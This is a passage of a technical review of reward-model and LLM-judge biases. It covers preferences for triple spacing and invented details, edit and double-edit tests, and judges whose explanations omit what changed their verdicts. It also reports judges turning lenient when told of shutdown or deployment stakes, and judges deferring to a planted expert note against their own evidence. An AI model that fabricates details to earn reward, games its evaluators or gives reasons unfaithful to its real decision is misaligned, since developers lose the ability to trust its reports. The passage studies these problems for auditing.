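The strangest finding is that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to an answer with three spaces between words instead of one. The search came to it by accident. One of the original answers to questions about politics contained a typo, which led to a proposal about spelling errors:

| Proposed attribute | Reward model's bias strength | Judge's win rate |
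|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two attributes, so a search that kept only successful proposals would have stopped there. These figures come from small batches, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. When the researchers tested triple spacing on the other topics, with 240 pairs per topic, the preference appeared for most but not all conversational prompts that asked for plain text.

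The other case matters more for users. For questions about made-up events, one attribute from the search was a short quotation from a named official, without a source. In one pair, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about specific newspaper articles. The edited version added that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had called the story false. The researchers suspected that the reward model had a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute, which was specific invented details that are subtly false. Its bias strength was 2.52 points, give or take 0.51, and the judge picked the version with the inventions only 15.6 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93 percent chance of winning. Training a policy against this reward model would therefore strongly reward it for making things up when asked about events that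 never happened.

This example also shows that the search can find a special case of a preference before anyone has described the broader preference. "Includes a quotation from an official" pointed to a real preference but described it too narrowly.

### Testing the search with implanted biases

To get some idea of how many biases the search missed beyond the ten confirmed, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy implanted biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step of the search proposed them. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", markdown headings, and lists. The program added a fixed bonus to the score of any answer with the attribute. A copy of the same model served as the judge, with the bonus turned into a penalty. Random noise in both scores represented everything else that affects them.

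The language model often proposed the implanted attribute even when the noise nearly hid the bonus. The researchers think this means the proposals don't depend strictly on the scores. The language model probably also names attributes that stand out, so a proposal isn't evidence of a bias until an edit test confirms it.

Detection depended heavily on how common the attribute was, and worked best when many answers had it and many didn't. Triple spacing appeared in none of the original answers, so the first step had no example of it to work from, and the search reached it only through later variations. The test used only ten trials per condition and three conspicuous attributes. It left out the evolutionary rounds, so the share of biases that the whole search finds is still unknown.

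### Which of these a critique would mention

Skywork-V2-8B writes no critiques, so what a generative reward model with the same preferences would write is guesswork:

| Edit that might raise the score | Likely wording in a critique |
|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Nothing, or a complaint about formatting |
| Invented quotation from an official | "Gives specific evidence" |
| Explanations in brackets | "Explains technical terms" |
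| "Hope this helps!" at the end | "Friendly tone", or nothing |

A critique can easily cite an attribute that has a respectable name. Bracketed explanations would probably appear in a list of attributes mined from critiques, and an edit test would confirm that they affect the score. Triple spacing would not appear there, because hardly any human critic has praised it and the model has no stated reasons to imitate.

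The invented quotation is the most difficult case for mining. The critiques would cite specific evidence and the edit would raise the score, so the stated criterion would look confirmed. The developer would then list the model as valuing evidence when it rewards the appearance of evidence. To detect this, the developer would need edits that replace true details with false ones of the same kind. A tool described in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combines the two approaches by checking whether a model cites the attribute that changed its decision.

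### Comparing reward models with people

A model's preference for an attribute is not necessarily a mistake, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares models' preferences with people's on the same edited pairs. It covers five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, the researchers made pairs for 100 questions and had three people judge each pair. They tested four scalar reward models, all trained on Skywork's preference data, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

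The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a reward model prefers the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. The models preferred the list-like version in 89.5 percent of pairs, compared with 60.1 percent for the longer version. But they disagreed with people in only about 15 percent of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too.

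Vagueness was a worse problem. A vague answer makes many general claims, such as that exercise "supports health", instead of a few specific ones, such as that it reduces visceral fat. The questions here were mostly about language-processing research, where a vague answer is little use. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs. The researchers suggest that vague statements may not be penalized in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

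The sycophancy questions all contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. The similar rates make the models look well calibrated, but the models often preferred flattery in different conversations than people did. They disagreed with the majority on 40.6 percent of pairs, which is not much better than the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

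The LLM judges preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs. This is another reason not to assume that findings about prompted judges apply to trained reward models. It also suggests that the automated search could miss flattery, because the search reports an attribute only if its judge dislikes it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than these three judges and may not share their preference, but human judgment would be a safer standard for this attribute.

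The researchers also fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had more of the attribute. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The models had already favoured flattery less often than people did, so a developer who trained them against it without measuring this first would have made them slightly worse.

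### Changes that should not matter

Developers can also use edits to test whether a reward model still ranks the better of two answers higher. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models this way, using ten kinds of edit. Five changed the user's prompt, for instance by adding typing errors or an irrelevant username. The other five changed the answers by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding markdown structure, translating them into another language, or combining translation with added length and structure.

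For each pair, they calculated the model's confidence in the better answer, $\sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$, before and after the edit. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To check whether the average loss could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual losses many times and counted how often the resulting average was at least as large as the real one.

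On the chat questions, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, synonyms did so for 20, and making the answers longer did so for only four. For Skywork-V2-8B, the model with the triple-spacing preference, the effect sizes were 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, while extra length raised its confidence. Even the prompt edits had effects. For example, adding an irrelevant username after the question had an effect size of 0.50 on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an older reward model.

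These figures don't measure how strongly a model is biased. A model that scores longer answers higher can still pass, because if lengthening both answers raises their scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. A loss of confidence can also be appropriate, since replacing words with synonyms can make a good answer worse, and the model's confidence should then fall.

Three of the 26 were general models that the researchers prompted to act as judges and to ignore length, formatting and language. Translation still significantly lowered the confidence of all three, and markdown structure did the same for two. Poor translations might account for part of this, but the results suggest that telling a judge to use or ignore a criterion doesn't determine what affects its verdict.

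Zang and colleagues also trained policies with five reward models that had small losses of confidence and five that had large ones. With each reward model, they trained one policy on normal data and one on data with the same kinds of edits, then had GPT-5 compare the two policies' answers. The larger a reward model's losses had been, the worse the policy trained on edited data did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Ten models chosen partly from the extremes tend to give a high correlation, and the audit and the training both used chat data from the same benchmark. The result is still useful evidence that weaknesses found by editing carry over to the policy.

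### When an edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to all of these results is that an edit rarely changes only the intended attribute. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The "longer" version mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol levels, so it contains new facts and more technical vocabulary as well as more words. A reward model could score it higher even if length had no effect on its scores.

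One response is to make the edits as small as possible. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy told their editors to keep length, style and tone roughly the same and not to correct any mistakes. A language model then rated most of the pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target attribute. That is reassuring, but the language model checked for changes that matter to a reader, and a reward model that responds to triple spaces may respond to changes this check would miss.

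Some edits don't require a language model. A short script can triple the spaces in a text, and Fein and colleagues used two fixed templates for hedging that differ only in the intended words. This works only for attributes that a program or a set phrase can express.

Using several models as editors reduces the influence of any one model's habits. For example, GPT-5 mini might smooth the prose whenever it adds a quotation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 might not. But language models share many habits, and most probably correct typos.

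Reber and colleagues offer a cleverer solution, which is to edit every answer twice. An editor first removes the attribute, then puts it back, and the reward model scores only the two edited versions. Whatever else the editor does to a text, such as fixing its spelling, should now be present in both. For an original answer $y$ that has the attribute, the difference is:

$$\delta = R(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(x, \text{Re}(y, 0))$$

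Here $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is the answer rewritten without the attribute, and $\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)$ is that version rewritten to include it again.

The researchers tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One such review began with "It" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great", it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected version to begin with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimate from single edits became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double edits stayed near zero.

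Double editing is guaranteed to work only if the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Spelling corrections plausibly meet both conditions. Edits to length may not meet the first, because an editor tends to add examples when it lengthens a text and delete them when it shortens one. The two versions then still differ in content, and further editing by the same model won't remove that difference.

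Reber and colleagues applied the method to well-known reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that the much-discussed length bias may be mainly a product of careless measurement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also uses double editing, and its 60.1 percent skew for length is consistent with a modest preference. The preference could still be strong in other reward models or on other kinds of questions.

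The automated search mostly skipped this correction. To save money, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy usually compared the edited answer with the untouched original, since few originals already had the attribute. This hardly matters for triple spacing, but it matters more when an edit adds a sentence to a bare refusal. One candidate attribute was recommending a mental health professional to people distressed by a conspiracy theory, and in one pair the original answer was just "I can't help with that." Almost any relevant sentence might have raised that score. A placebo edit that adds a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the gain was due to the recommendation.

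*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recognise attributes inside a reward model. It gives the network a separate place for whatever all the rewrites have in common, so that the editor's traces aren't counted as changes in length or confidence.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Bias strength is an average over prompts, so it can hide a preference that appears only on some kinds of prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured seven formatting preferences of Skywork-V2-8B on 512 varied prompts and found that it favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. Plausibly, people comparing instructions tend to choose numbered steps, and the reward model learned this preference for that kind of question.

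An average can hide this. Suppose lists add 1 point on how-to questions and subtract 0.1 points on everything else. If one prompt in ten is a how-to question, the overall bias strength is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.01, and a developer would conclude that lists don't affect the score. Zang and colleagues also found that their edits had little effect on the models' confidence on mathematics and programming questions, but much more on chat and safety. *BiasReducer* therefore ranks the attributes again for each new dataset before correcting the reward model.

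A stated criterion should be tested on the kind of prompt where the critiques mention it. If "well structured" comes up mainly in critiques of how-to guides, edits to poems can't show that structure has no effect on the scores of guides.

### Critiques as a source of proposals

An edit test can only check attributes that somebody has thought of. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers five, and Zang and colleagues chose ten kinds of edit. The automated search takes its proposals from scored answers, so it depends less on the researchers' imagination, but it does depend on which attributes occur in those answers.

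Critiques could add to these proposals, and some evidence suggests that written reasons are a better starting point than a fixed list. He et al. asked GPT-4o to explain in its own words why one answer had scored higher than another. Depending on the reward model, 35 to 38 percent of its reasons passed both edits, adding the behaviour and removing it. When GPT-4o instead chose from a list of predefined attributes, as in an earlier method, only 19 to 23 percent passed. Most of the free-form reasons still failed, but GPT-4o had only the answers and their ranking to work from. A generative reward model explaining its own verdicts might do better.

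In the invented example of 1,000 critiques, the model often praised answers as thorough, and longer answers usually won. The developer could edit answers to test whether the model values thoroughness, length or both. They take the shorter answer from each pair and make two new versions. One adds 80 words that only repeat its content. The other covers an additional case but stays at the original length, because the developer cuts some filler. If only the first version wins more often than the original did, the model uses "thorough" to mean long. If only the second does, the model values thoroughness, as its critiques indicated. If both do, the model values both, and the developer can compare the sizes of the two effects.

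Such tests are affordable. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice. Testing thirty mined attributes on 240 prompts each would mean rewriting 7,200 answers twice, which would cost about $17 at the same rate, though most chatbot answers are longer than a film review. At that price, a developer could also test attributes proposed from scored answers, which are more likely to include something like triple spacing.

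## What critiques leave out

An edit test can show that an attribute moves a reward model's score, but not whether the model's critiques mention it. If they don't, mining the critiques will miss the attribute. Researchers have studied such omissions mostly in LLM judges. When they change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, the verdict often moves and the explanation doesn't mention the change. It is less clear what this means for reward models, because much of the evidence comes from labels attached to answers, brief explanations and older judges.

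### Faithfulness and unverbalized bias

A critique is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the verdict, and plausible to the degree that people find its reasons convincing. "Answer A is better organised" is a plausible reason in almost any comparison, but it is unfaithful if the model would still have picked A with A's paragraphs shuffled. A critique can be unfaithful by leaving out an attribute that affected the verdict, by citing one that didn't, or by doing both in a single sentence.

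Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, give a formal condition for faithfulness. If $X$ stands for the properties of the texts that determine the ranking $r$, and $e$ is the explanation, then

$$P(r \mid X, e) = P(r \mid X)$$

Under this condition, someone who knows $X$ learns nothing more about the verdict by reading the explanation. The condition fits reward models badly. An empty explanation satisfies it, and an honest critique can violate it if a generative reward model writes the critique before the verdict. A sampled critique that happens to identify an error may then lead to a different verdict from one that misses it.

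Tapwal and colleagues don't test this condition directly, since nobody can list everything in $X$. They test cue invariance instead, which requires that changing an irrelevant cue changes neither the verdict nor the measurable properties of the explanation. They describe it as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. It also isn't quite the same as faithfulness, since a judge that openly chose an answer because an expert wrote it would fail the test even though its explanation was accurate.

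Omissions are easier to define. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, an unverbalized bias is a concept that shifts a model's decisions without the model citing it as a reason. The researchers make two versions of each input $x$, one that promotes a concept $c$ and one that diminishes it. $D^+$ is the set of inputs for which the model accepts only the first version, and $D^-$ the set for which it accepts only the second. The concept is an unverbalized bias if the two sets differ significantly in size and

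$$\frac{1}{|D^+ \cup D^-|} \sum_{x \in D^+ \cup D^-} V(c, x) \le \tau$$

Here $V(c, x)$ is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the concept as a reason, and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ is 0.3, so the model may cite the concept in up to 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

For an invented example with a reward model, suppose a developer runs 400 comparisons, then pads one answer in each and runs them again. The winner changes in 60 comparisons. Padding turns a loser into a winner 45 times and a winner into a loser 15 times. McNemar's test, which the study uses, ignores the 340 unchanged comparisons and checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the other 60 this way:

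$$\frac{(45 - 15)^2}{45 + 15} = 15, \qquad p \approx 0.0001$$

If the developer tests 30 attributes at once, a Bonferroni correction lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017. Padding still meets the lower threshold, so it affects the verdicts.

Whether a bias toward length counts as unverbalized depends on which words the codebook treats as mentioning length. Suppose the critiques cite length by name in 6 of the 60 changed comparisons, and call the padded answer "thorough" or "detailed" in another 36. Counting only explicit mentions gives 10 percent, below the threshold, so the bias would count as unverbalized. Including "thorough" and "detailed" gives 70 percent, far above the threshold. The study's definition includes paraphrases and implicit references, which favours the higher figure. But the padding did not make the answers more thorough, so a developer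 who took those critiques at face value would be misled.

The 30 percent threshold suits someone who reads critiques one at a time. An attribute cited in 20 percent of the changed cases counts as unverbalized, but a developer who pools thousands of critiques could still find it, though low on the list.

### Stated or unstated, operative or inert

Any attribute is either stated in the critiques or not, and either operative or inert, meaning that changing it leaves the score alone:

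| | Operative | Inert |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | Critiques praise step-by-step working, and removing it lowers the score | Critiques praise concise answers, but cutting padding doesn't change the score |
| **Unstated** | Triple spaces raise the score, and no critique mentions them | Answers that begin with a vowel score the same as others, and no critique mentions it |

The example of concise answers is invented. The others come from tests of scalar reward models: RM-Mistral-7B's preference for worked steps, Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces, and the vowel check that Reber et al. used because it shouldn't matter. Those models don't write critiques, so the table describes a hypothetical generative reward model with the same preferences.

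Mining the critiques finds the attributes in the top row but doesn't show which of the two cells each belongs in. Praise for concise answers, for example, could have a high mention rate and a high lift in either cell. An edit test can determine which cell is correct. Mining gives no information about the bottom row. Most attributes there are harmless, like the vowel, but some are preferences, such as triple spacing, that a developer can find only by getting proposals from a source other than the critiques.

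The table doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. A reward model may write that answers are "too long" even though padding raises its scores. Length is then both stated and operative, but the critiques get the direction of its effect wrong. This is a realistic risk because reward models differ in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues found that an older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance when correct and incorrect answers had their original lengths, but strongly preferred correct answers when they were verbose. Several newer models penalised verbosity so much that they could prefer a concise wrong answer to a longer correct one.

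### Labels that change the verdict

Labels provide the simplest test of omission because the experimenter can swap them without changing the answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions and explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from the creative writing benchmark LitBench. Below each pair, the prompt included a one-sentence label for each text, for example that Response 1 was written in 2025 and Response 2 in 1950. Other labels described the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity, or attributed the text to a person, an expert or a language model. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

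The verdict shift rate is the difference in how often the judge picks the first answer under the two arrangements. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72 percent of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42 percent when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that refer to the label, averaged over both arrangements. It was zero in this case.

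Some of the results from the later study show how much the judges varied:

| Judge | Texts | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations citing the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ELI5 | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

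A faithful judge need not cite the date in every explanation. A shift of 30 points means the labels decided at least 30 of the 100 comparisons, so a faithful GPT-4o would have cited the date in at least 30 percent of its explanations. By the same reasoning, the minimum for Qwen3-235B was 32 percent, and it cited the date in 57 percent. The date still affected its verdicts, but it acknowledged the date fairly often, and mining its critiques would have found the preference. The averages don't show whether it cited the date in the comparisons that the date decided.

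On LitBench, Qwen3-235B cited the date in only 5 percent of its explanations, although its verdicts shifted by 29 points. Across all judges and labels, the average shift was larger on stories than on factual answers (23 points against 18), but acknowledgment was less common (2 percent against 10). An audit of critiques about factual answers may therefore reveal little about what drives scores for creative writing.

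Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity, but its verdicts barely changed, so ethnicity looks like a criterion that is stated but not applied. However, the acknowledgment rate counts all mentions, which aren't always reasons for the verdict. The verdict shift is also a net figure, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Gender labels had small, inconsistent effects, and no judge ever mentioned them.

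The design made omissions likely. The prompt told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, and to give a brief reason after choosing. The reason came too late to affect the verdict and left little room to mention secondary influences. The date is also somewhat relevant, since a factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. It may have been reasonable for GPT-4o to consider the date, but its explanations didn't mention it.

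### Longer reasoning cites more

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned before deciding whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. This makes the study a better guide to critiques that come before a score. Another language model read 30 applications from each task and proposed concepts that might affect the decisions. A language model then rewrote the applications to add or remove each concept.

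Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated a pair of loan applications that had the same financial details but differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Mining these explanations would have recorded the debt-to-income ratio both times. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

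The study also found hidden preferences for women in all three tasks. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications with a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. All the reported hidden effects were between 1.5 and 6 points.

The number of concepts that the models did cite is just as relevant to mining. An appendix gives the counts for six of the models, leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast. Added up by task, where each concept counts once per model, they are:

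| Task | Reported as unverbalized | No significant effect | Dropped: cited in ordinary reasoning | Dropped: cited when decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 21 | 165 | 80 | 274 |
| Loans | 17 | 122 | 418 | 355 |
| Admissions | 11 | 36 | 377 | 50 |
| Total | 49 | 323 | 875 | 679 |

Of 1,926 cases, the pipeline dropped 1,554 because the models cited the concept too often, and reported only 49 as unverbalized biases. This is encouraging for mining critiques, but it is unknown how many of the 1,554 cited concepts affected decisions. The pipeline never tested the 875 that the models cited in ordinary reasoning, so some of them may have had no effect. The appendix describes the other 679 as significant, but the method drops cited concepts before the significance test, mostly in a first round that used about 200 applications.

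A follow-up test on the hiring task gives firmer evidence. English proficiency raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79 percent of its reasoning. This stated preference was more than three times as large as the largest unstated one. In the loan task, English proficiency had effects of 2 to 5 points on three models, which mostly didn't cite it. Models can therefore cite an attribute for one kind of input and omit it for another.

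The language model that checked for citations also made mistakes. It agreed with human labels 84 percent of the time, and it tended to find citations where people didn't. When the researchers instructed a Gemma model to follow 40 preferences secretly, the pipeline caught 34 of them and missed the other six because it wrongly marked them as cited. The true number of unverbalized biases is therefore probably higher than 49.

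### Leniency and a suspicious zero

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme omission. Three judges labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The system prompt either contained no background information or stated that the scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, shut down or deployed to millions of users. The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, which flagged 23.3 percent of subtly harmful responses instead of 33.1 percent when told that high scores would lead to deployment. A search of its reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no reference to these consequences.

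The leniency is modest. Averaged over two safety datasets, the share of responses the judges flagged fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the 9.8-point drop is the largest of dozens of results. In several results on one of the datasets, WildGuard, the judges flagged more responses. The comparison also lacks a placebo, such as an equally long but neutral message in the system prompt. All three messages tended to make the judges more lenient, even the promise of deployment, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any important-sounding text.

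The count of zero is harder to accept. Gupta and colleagues searched for fragments of text that included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A model that reasons about thousands of responses, many of them dangerous, would probably use one of these words by chance. The zero suggests that the search may not have worked, perhaps because it wasn't run on the full reasoning. Keyword searches usually find too much rather than too little. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measures how often two chat models acknowledge biases while solving maths problems, a keyword method flagged more responses than human labellers did. Until someone reads a sample of the reasoning, the result is weak evidence that the judge never acknowledged the stakes.

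Leniency would also matter less in a reward model, because raising both answers' scores equally doesn't change the preference between them. It could still cause harm by raising the scores of borderline answers more than those of good ones, which is roughly what happened here.

### When the attribute is in the answer

Length, flattery and hedging are part of the answer, unlike labels and system messages. This could make them easier for a judge to cite, because it can present them as qualities of the text. They could also be harder to recognise in the critiques, because the judge may give them more respectable names.

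Tapwal and colleagues tested this for length and confidence by having five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare summaries. They expected the judges to describe extra length as "detail" and certainty as "precision". In one test, they added redundant text to a summary, and in another they rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. With an ordinary judging prompt, each edit moved about 4 to 11 percent of the verdicts toward the edited summary. The explanations matched the edit in 30 to 55 percent of cases for length and 48 to 67 percent for confidence.

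Structured criteria made the judges favor padding more. When the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the padded summary gained 9 to 14 points, even though conciseness was on the list. The share of explanations that matched the edit rose to between 48 and 70 percent. A developer who read those critiques would probably have found plenty of praise for detail, but would have needed the edits to learn that the detail was padding.

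These percentages are rough. A program calculated them by comparing the explanations with descriptions of each cue, and Tapwal and colleagues warn that such measures depend on the program and are useful only for relative comparisons. They studied only pairs of summaries and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. It would also help to know how often the judges praise detail when neither summary has padding. If they do so in 40 percent of those cases, a 40 percent rate with padding would not show that padding prompts the praise.

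Citations are a clearer case. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested three recent judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source titles, citation markers or similar signs of evidence, so the correct verdict was a tie. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. When that version won, nearly all of each judge's explanations mentioned sources or citations, and they often called the answer better supported or more verifiable.

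Other versions had only some of these additions. Source labels alone strongly affected the verdicts, and extra length didn't account for the effect, so the explanations named the attribute that changed the verdicts. Mining the explanations would have found this preference easily. But the citations were conspicuous and were the only difference between the answers, so the judge had little else to write about. In ordinary pairs, the judge would have many other differences to write about and might not mention citations.

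*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges for twelve biases and found a similar contrast between what judges cite and what they don't. In its case studies, a judge openly favoured answers with invented citations. Judges also gave a revised answer a different score when they could see that it was a revision, but never gave this as a reason. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 20 to 35 percent of verdicts, compared with 2 to 12 percent for adding length. The study doesn't measure how often the judges cited tone when it changed their verdicts.

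Sycophancy has received less attention here than length or confidence. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses edited answers to measure how much length, assertiveness and flattery shift judges' preferences, but a brief search found no study of how often judges cite flattery when it decides the verdict. A judge might politely describe flattery as "warm" or "supportive", as it might describe a long answer as "thorough", so a developer should first use edits to check claims that an answer is warm or supportive.

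A bias found in one judge may be absent or reversed in another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that several judges preferred answers with added filler, while a Claude model preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. So when a critique faults an answer for being "too detailed", that reason could be accurate for one judge and misleading for another.

### Newer judges

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the idea that newer models omit less because they reason at greater length, although it again uses a message added to the prompt. Four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether an AI agent had completed a task such as moving records to a new database. They could run code and inspect the results. The researchers added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the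 opposite verdict from the one the judge had given without the note. The note overturned up to 40 percent of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

Brown and colleagues had another language model compare each changed judgment with the original one. In 67 to 75 percent of the harmful changes for the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. In one case, it confirmed that all 200 database rows had been moved and failed the agent anyway. Someone who read the full record could see that the evidence didn't explain the verdict. The records would be much more misleading in the remaining cases, where the judge invented support for the expert's claim or stopped looking once it found something consistent with it.

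Developers who mine critiques need to keep the whole reasoning text when it is available, because the judge may have reached a correct conclusion and then abandoned it. If they extract claims only from the last paragraph, they may lose that conclusion. They also need to keep the claims linked to the verdict, because a conflict between the two is the sign of a problem.

GPT-5.5 was open about citations and the Claude judges deferred visibly, which suggests that GPT-4o's acknowledgment rates of zero don't hold for all judges. These results don't show that judges have improved in general, because no study here compared the acknowledgment rates of old and new judges on the same test.

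### From judges to trained reward models

The studies of acknowledgment all use general models prompted to judge or decide. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies Ye and colleagues' list of biases to seven LLM judges and eight models of another kind, but explicitly leaves out reward models. It is well established that a prompted judge can shift its verdict without citing the cause. It is a reasonable guess that a trained reward model does the same for length, flattery or hedging, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

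Trained reward models may omit more from their critiques, because preference training can teach a model to respond to features that no person would name, such as triple spaces. Training a model to match human reasons, as Wang and colleagues do, might not help. It rewards reasons that people would give, which makes critiques more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

There are also reasons to think critiques omit less. A generative reward model normally writes its critique before its score, whereas Marioriyad et al. asked for only a brief reason after the choice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests that models that reason first mention many of the concepts they consider, and that the effects they don't mention tend to be small. But even small effects can matter in a reward model, because training can amplify them.

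A developer could measure what a reward model's critiques omit by testing it on edited pairs. For each attribute, they would edit one answer in several hundred comparisons, collect the critiques from comparisons where the winner changed, and count how many cite the attribute by name, how many use a polite substitute and how many do neither. If the model samples its critiques at random, they should also rerun the unedited pairs, because some winners would change anyway. Mining can find attributes that the critiques cite by name. An attribute that appears only under a polite substitute needs a note in the codebook. If the critiques don't cite an attribute at all, it needs regular edit tests, because more critiques of the same kind are unlikely to reveal it.

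## Whether the critique produces the score

A generative reward model may write its critique first and still base its score directly on the answer rather than on the critique. A developer can test this by changing the critique, leaving the answer alone, and checking whether the score changes.

### Critique-out-Loud

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) introduced reward models that write a critique and then return a score. They did this because an ordinary scalar model has to assess an answer in a single pass through the network, without first working anything out in writing.

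A Critique-out-Loud model keeps the layer that predicts the next word and adds a reward head, a small layer that outputs the score. It scores one answer at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the model first samples a critique $c$. The head then computes the score $r(x, y, c)$ from all three.

Training takes three steps. First, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, writes critiques of both answers in each preference pair, and the reward model learns to imitate them. The reward model then writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the larger model's. Finally, the head learns to score answers from these critiques with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, while the rest of the network is still trained to write critiques.

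The researchers compared these models with scalar models built on the same Llama 3 base models. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, rose by 4.65 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the reward models picked the best of 16 answers to a prompt, with the chosen answers' win rate against a fixed opponent rising by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

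Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that the head uses the critique. Training the network to imitate a 405-billion-parameter critic could improve how it represents answers, and the head would then score them more accurately even without using the critique.

In a more informative ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method), Ankner and colleagues trained the head on critiques from the larger, 405-billion-parameter model instead of the reward model's own. In use, the head still received the reward model's own critiques, and its accuracy was 5.60 points lower for the small reward model and 3.03 lower for the large one. The drop more than cancelled the small model's gain over a scalar model. A head that ignored critiques should have lost little accuracy, so this one had probably learned to rely on something in the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques that was missing from the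 reward model's own. It may have been hints about which answer was preferred, because the 405-billion-parameter model had also labelled the preferred answers.

The researchers also sampled up to 16 critiques per answer and averaged the scores. This helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 and 0.49 points. If chance differences between critiques often decided which answer scored higher, averaging should have helped more. The small gain could mean that the head mostly ignores the critique, or that the model writes nearly the same critique every time.

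### Swapping the critique

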